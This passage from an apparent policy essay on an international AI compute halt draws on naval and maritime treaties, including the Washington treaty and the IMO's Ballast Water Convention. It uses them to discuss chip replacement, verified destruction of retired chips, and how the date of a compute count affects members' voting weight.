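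A halt could adopt a similar rule for broken chips. If a member replaced a failed H100 with a GB300, its compute would rise by 1.5 H100e, so the treaty should require it to retire other chips totalling that amount or limit the replacement to similar hardware. Letting members replace working chips at a fixed age would be riskier. If the age were five years, members could replace many chips during a long halt and finish it with newer fleets that used less power and were easier to hide. A ban on age-based replacement, like the pause in building battleships, would avoid this.

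The Washington treaty also defined how a ship had to be retired. Within months, the navy had to remove or destroy equipment such as guns and ammunition so that the ship could no longer fight. It then had to sink the ship, break it up or convert it to a target. A halt needs a similar rule, because a state could declare a working chip broken and move it to a secret site. Inspectors should check the serial number of every retired chip and watch its destruction.

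The members could keep counting a destroyed chip toward voting weight if it was in the original count. At a failure rate of 1 percent a year, this would distort the voting shares only slightly, and no government would have a reason to hide its failed chips. If a member's losses were much larger, the treaty body could review them separately.

The naval treaties also dealt with changes in measurement. The Washington treaty defined "standard displacement" as the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Ships already in service kept the tonnage their governments had given them, and only later ships had to use the new definition. This avoided disputes over existing ships but preserved any differences between national methods. For chips, the maker's specification provides a common rating, so a treaty would need such a compromise less.

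### Choosing the measurement date

The members can fix the votes using a count from one date, recount at intervals, or average several counts. Suppose a state has 1 million of the members' 10 million H100e at two annual counts and doubles its fleet before the third, while the other members' fleets stay the same. The state gets 10 percent of the votes if the baseline predates the purchase and 18 percent if the members use the new count. If they average the three counts, it has 1.33 million of 10.33 million H100e and gets 13 percent.

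A frozen baseline works best if chip production also stops, because the fleet would then change slowly. The treaty could count chips that makers had already produced for a state by the baseline date, so that states such as the UAE are not penalized for having chips still on order.

The members will need to update the count if factories keep making chips. The Washington treaty provided for a conference after eight years to consider technical changes, but the world's AI compute can multiply in that time. A recount every two years would be more accurate, but it would bring back the incentive to buy or move chips before each count. Averaging counts over time would weaken that incentive.

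Another shipping treaty, the Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling, uses a longer look-back. One of its conditions for taking effect is based on its members' maximum annual recycling volume over the preceding ten years (IMO (2016)). A halt treaty could count each state's highest verified compute over a set number of years. A state would then lose no votes while its chips were under repair or in storage, but it could also keep votes for chips it had sold, unless inspectors subtracted transfers.

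### The Ballast Water Convention's recounts

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) has already had to decide whether the states that had joined a treaty held enough of a changing world fleet. Its Ballast Water Management Convention, adopted in 2004, requires ships to manage the water they carry for stability because it can spread invasive species. The convention would enter into force a year after at least 30 states, together holding 35 percent of the world's merchant tonnage, had joined.

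Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana joined the convention in November 2015, bringing the number of states to 47. Tonnage figures released that December suggested that the convention might have only just reached 35 percent, according to IMO (2015). But the figures were for calculating members' dues and included some unverified entries. They also used data from June 30, while the IMO normally used data from December 31 for treaties. Some member states had also gained or lost ships since June. The Secretary-General asked for a complete check of the tonnage at the time the three states joined.

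| Date of announcement or data | States | Share of world tonnage |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016, during the check | 47 | At most 34.56% |
| December 31, 2015, verified data | 47 | 34.35% |
| End of February 2016, with Belgium | 48 | 34.82% |
| September 8, 2016, with Finland | 52 | 35.1441% |

IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* gives the January figure, and ECO Magazine's *IMO* gives the verified result. The 47 states had missed the condition by 0.65 percentage points. Finland's accession met it, and the convention entered into force on September 8, 2017 (IMO (2016)). If the November accessions had been enough, it would have entered into force on November 24, 2016, more than nine months earlier.

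The shortage of tonnage did not last. By January 2017, two more accessions, including Panama's, had raised the total to 53.30 percent (IMO, 2017). One large registry had more effect than all the small states whose ships the IMO had spent weeks checking. A compute vote could have the same problem, since one decision by the United States or China would outweigh many disputes over smaller chip fleets.

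The IMO kept the unverified figures for dues but did not use them to decide whether the convention was in force. A halt treaty should separate its figures in the same way. Before anyone votes, it should name the date and the data it will use to determine the result, and it should apply that date to the whole world total. If the treaty body updated one member's fleet to December but left the others at June, it could credit the same chips to two states or miss them altogether.
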